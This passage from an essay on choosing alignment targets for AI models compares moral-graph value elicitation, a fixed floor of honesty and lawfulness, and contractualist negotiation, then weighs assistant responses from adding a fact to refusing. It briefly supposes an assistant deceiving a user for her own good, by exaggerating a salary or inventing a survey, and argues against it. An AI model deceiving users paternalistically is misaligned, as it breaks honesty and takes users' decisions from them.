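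GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about how ChatGPT should respond. If she answered with a rule or a slogan, it asked about her own past choices and what she had paid attention to when making them. It used her answers to write a "values card", a short list of things to attend to in such a situation, and she could ask for changes. For example, a card about honesty might include looking for phrases that a listener could misread.

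Participants next judged which values were wiser in a given context. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other, because it clarifies what mattered about the other value or balances it with something else. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person in each had become wiser. In the homework case, participants agreed that a parent became wiser by moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity. They did not rank igniting curiosity against a healthy family environment, since a parent who moved between those would only be paying attention to something else.

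If a majority agreed that one value was wiser than another, the researchers drew an arrow to the wiser one. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links to them. Suppose many people think frankness is wiser than keeping the peace, while a smaller group compares frankness with tact and most of them think tact is wiser. Frankness has more direct votes, but PageRank can still rank tact first because some of the support for frankness passes along the arrow to tact.

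This can help a minority with relevant experience. The researchers found 60 conversations in which a participant said she had had or considered an abortion. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value in them, appearing in about 13. As the researchers added more participants' judgements, it rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. This is encouraging if you worry that majorities drown out the people a norm burdens, although it is only one value in one scenario.

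About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly in the graph. Three quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants.

### Does the moral graph filter out social pressure?

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that rousing speeches and social pressure have less effect on values cards than on slogans, because people can describe in detail only the values they have lived by. But the believer has lived by her norm for years, and could describe it in more detail than most people could describe their commitment to equality. Asking for detail may therefore help filter out values people picked up from a recent speech, but it doesn't filter out norms they were raised with.

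Their evidence is also indirect. They had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first message was, and compared the ratings with whether the participant said the final values expressed what they cared about. People who began with slogans were as satisfied as everyone else, which suggests that the interviewer didn't force an alien view on them. This result doesn't show where the participants' values came from, since Benson's student would be just as satisfied with a card about looking one's best.

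In one published interview, a participant began by writing that abortion is murder. She later said that she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, but had since matured in her faith. Under her card, "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She said three times that she could accept this only for Christians, but the interviewer submitted the card without that restriction.

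The card expresses a more tolerant view than hers, but ChatGPT would still support religious obedience by following it. The same could happen with the believer in the promotion case, whose rule that "a wife should earn less than her husband" might become a card about "ways to help my partner feel needed". Hardly anyone would object to that wording, which makes it harder to challenge than the original rule, but an assistant guided by it could still steer wives away from better jobs.

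The vote on wisdom might correct such a card. In the abortion case, participants preferred a value called "Faith-anchored personal growth", which gives more room to a person's own conscience. But GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. A direct test would give half the participants a story about a parent who moves from discipline to curiosity, and the other half an equally convincing story about the reverse. If both groups said the parent had grown wiser, the vote would mostly measure how persuasive GPT-4's stories are.

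The result would also depend on who votes. The researchers don't know how well the method would work in countries such as Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates. In Mali, where 80% of women said genital cutting should continue, a majority might well judge the mother who comes to accept it wiser than the one who resists. Klingefjord and colleagues say their method can't resolve conflicts where one side can gain only at the other's expense, and many oppressive norms involve such conflicts.

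The moral graph is therefore a promising way to find out the values behind people's slogans, and perhaps to learn from those with experience. There is no good evidence yet that it removes social pressure.

### A floor that nobody can negotiate away

Kazeev and Phan think the problem is using human values as the alignment target at all. They point out that many harmful norms are widely held. By one UNICEF estimate, about 80% of children aged two to fourteen experience violent discipline in a given month, and about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. They say that an assistant that faithfully represented every group's view of gender roles would present biased views as options to choose from.

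The proposed alternative is a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. An assistant should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, but never by going below that floor. Above it, the assistant should adapt to the user's language and customs, and present the range of views where reasonable people weigh things differently, such as family duty against independence. It can always refuse if it can't help without going below the floor, but refusal shouldn't be its first resort.

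They agree with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that preferences are the wrong target, but object to negotiation as the remedy. If the negotiators hold bad norms, they will agree on those norms, and a fair procedure will make the result look legitimate. In Guinea in 2012, 92% of women accepted at least one reason for beating a wife. A representative group might have agreed that an assistant should tell a beaten wife how to avoid provoking her husband.

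A contractualist can reply that fair agreement requires more than a vote. On Scanlon's test, a wife could reasonably reject the rule even if none of the wives present did. This answers the objection, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't fully commit to that test. They lean towards standards that nobody could reasonably reject, though they allow that it may be enough for everyone to gain from a fair starting point. A contractualist who relies on Scanlon's test has also accepted a floor, because the test makes some rules unacceptable whatever the negotiators decide.

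Critics also say that Kazeev and Phan's floor is itself cultural, a package of Western Enlightenment ideas. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of the floor comes from some tradition, but they answer that each part of it has a benchmark outside people's preferences. The benchmark for accuracy is the facts, for competence the results of the help, for honesty the system's own estimate of what is true, and for lawfulness whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

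This is a good answer for accuracy. A claim about how many marriages end in divorce is right or wrong in every culture, no matter who first thought of counting them. The answer is weaker for competence, because somebody has to choose which results matter. Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine that. If the believer's goal is to be a good wife as she understands it, competent help means helping her decline.

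The larger difficulty is that the floor of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness doesn't clearly exclude the norms they most want to exclude. They say that gender roles have no external benchmark. By their own criterion, an assistant should then, it seems, adapt to its users on the norm about wives' pay, because it can follow that norm without lying or breaking the law. The floor might even allow help with genital cutting in a country where it is legal. The assistant would have to be accurate about the health risks, but it could then give a mother the address she asked for. To refuse, it needs a reason that concerns the girl, which Scanlon's test supplies and the floor doesn't.

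The floor is more useful against a well-meaning assistant. Kazeev and Phan point out that a system trained only to produce good results may learn to deceive people for their own benefit. An assistant that thought the woman should take the job could exaggerate the salary or invent a survey showing that most husbands approve. They rule out such deception, however good the result. The assistant may choose what to emphasise, as an honest doctor does, but it may not say anything it believes is false.

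Negotiated standards for an assistant therefore need both a contractualist limit and a requirement of honesty, because a majority might vote for a cruel rule or for an assistant that lies to people for their own good. The contractualist limit excludes rules that people could reasonably reject as too burdensome, and the requirement of honesty excludes such lies.

### From adding a fact to refusing

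Much of the disagreement about alignment targets matters less once we ask how the assistant will use its power. It could add a fact, ask a question, argue against the decision or refuse to write the message, and each of these needs a different justification.

The assistant should add a fact only if it has good reason to think that the fact is true and that the woman would care about it. It should ask a question only if it has reason to think her answer might affect what she wants to do. It can do both without a theory of autonomy or a verdict on her marriage. It should argue against declining only if it has a case that she is wrong about her own life. With the believer, a case that the norm is unjust to wives in general is not enough. It should refuse only if it has good reason to think that helping would seriously harm somebody or wrong someone other than her.

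Some invented numbers make the differences clearer. Suppose that changing a mistaken decision is worth 1,000 points to a woman, and that each response costs every woman who gets it some points in time, annoyance or disrespect. A response is worth using if

chance of a mistake × share of mistaken decisions it changes × 1,000 > cost.

| Response | Cost to each woman | Share of mistaken decisions it changes | Breaks even when the chance of a mistake is |
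|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fact | 1 | 20% | 0.5% |
| Ask a question | 5 | 50% | 1% |
| Argue against declining | 150 | 60% | 25% |
| Refuse to write the message | 100 | 5% | 200%, which is impossible |

In the earlier invented example, the chance that a woman was making a mistake was 16%, or 20% if she mentioned the norm. In both cases, the assistant should add a fact or ask a question but not argue. Arguing would be worthwhile only if the assistant had strong evidence that she had few options when she formed the preference, which could raise the chance to 40%. Refusing would never be worthwhile, because she can write the message herself and refusing would mostly insult her.

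Arguing can do a lot of harm, partly because a persuasive assistant will also talk some women into jobs they were right to turn down. The calculation also assumes that we know which decisions are mistakes, and the believer disputes that hers is one. Designers can justify having the assistant ask her a question even if they are quite unsure whether she is mistaken, but they would need to be more confident to justify a campaign to change her mind.

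The same response can affect a person more in some settings than in others. If an employer accepts letters only through its own assistant, the assistant's refusal to write one would stop the woman from declining at all. If the assistant is the only adviser she can safely talk to, its silence about a fact could matter more than it would for someone who can also ask her family or a trade union. PACT made models choose between the norm and the wish, so it can't show how well they handle these differences.

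Refusal is easier to justify when granting a request would burden someone else. A mother who asks for help arranging genital cutting for her daughter may sincerely believe in the practice, and may be right that other families will shun an uncut girl. The assistant can take the risk of shunning seriously and help her find families who have stopped the practice. It should still refuse to help arrange the cutting, because it would permanently injure the girl and she has no way to prevent it.

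Even a response that sways few people can have a large effect when an assistant uses it with everybody. If a million women a year asked for help declining a promotion, and a standard question led 2% of them to accept, whoever wrote the question would have changed 20,000 careers. A friend who asks the same question has to justify it only to the woman, but a company should be able to justify it to all the women who will hear it, including those who believe in the norm. The company should also check whether a different wording would have led them to the opposite decision. The choice of question is a more manageable subject than marriage for the negotiations that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. People who will never agree on who should earn more might still agree that an assistant should ask men and women the same question, and then write the letter they asked for.
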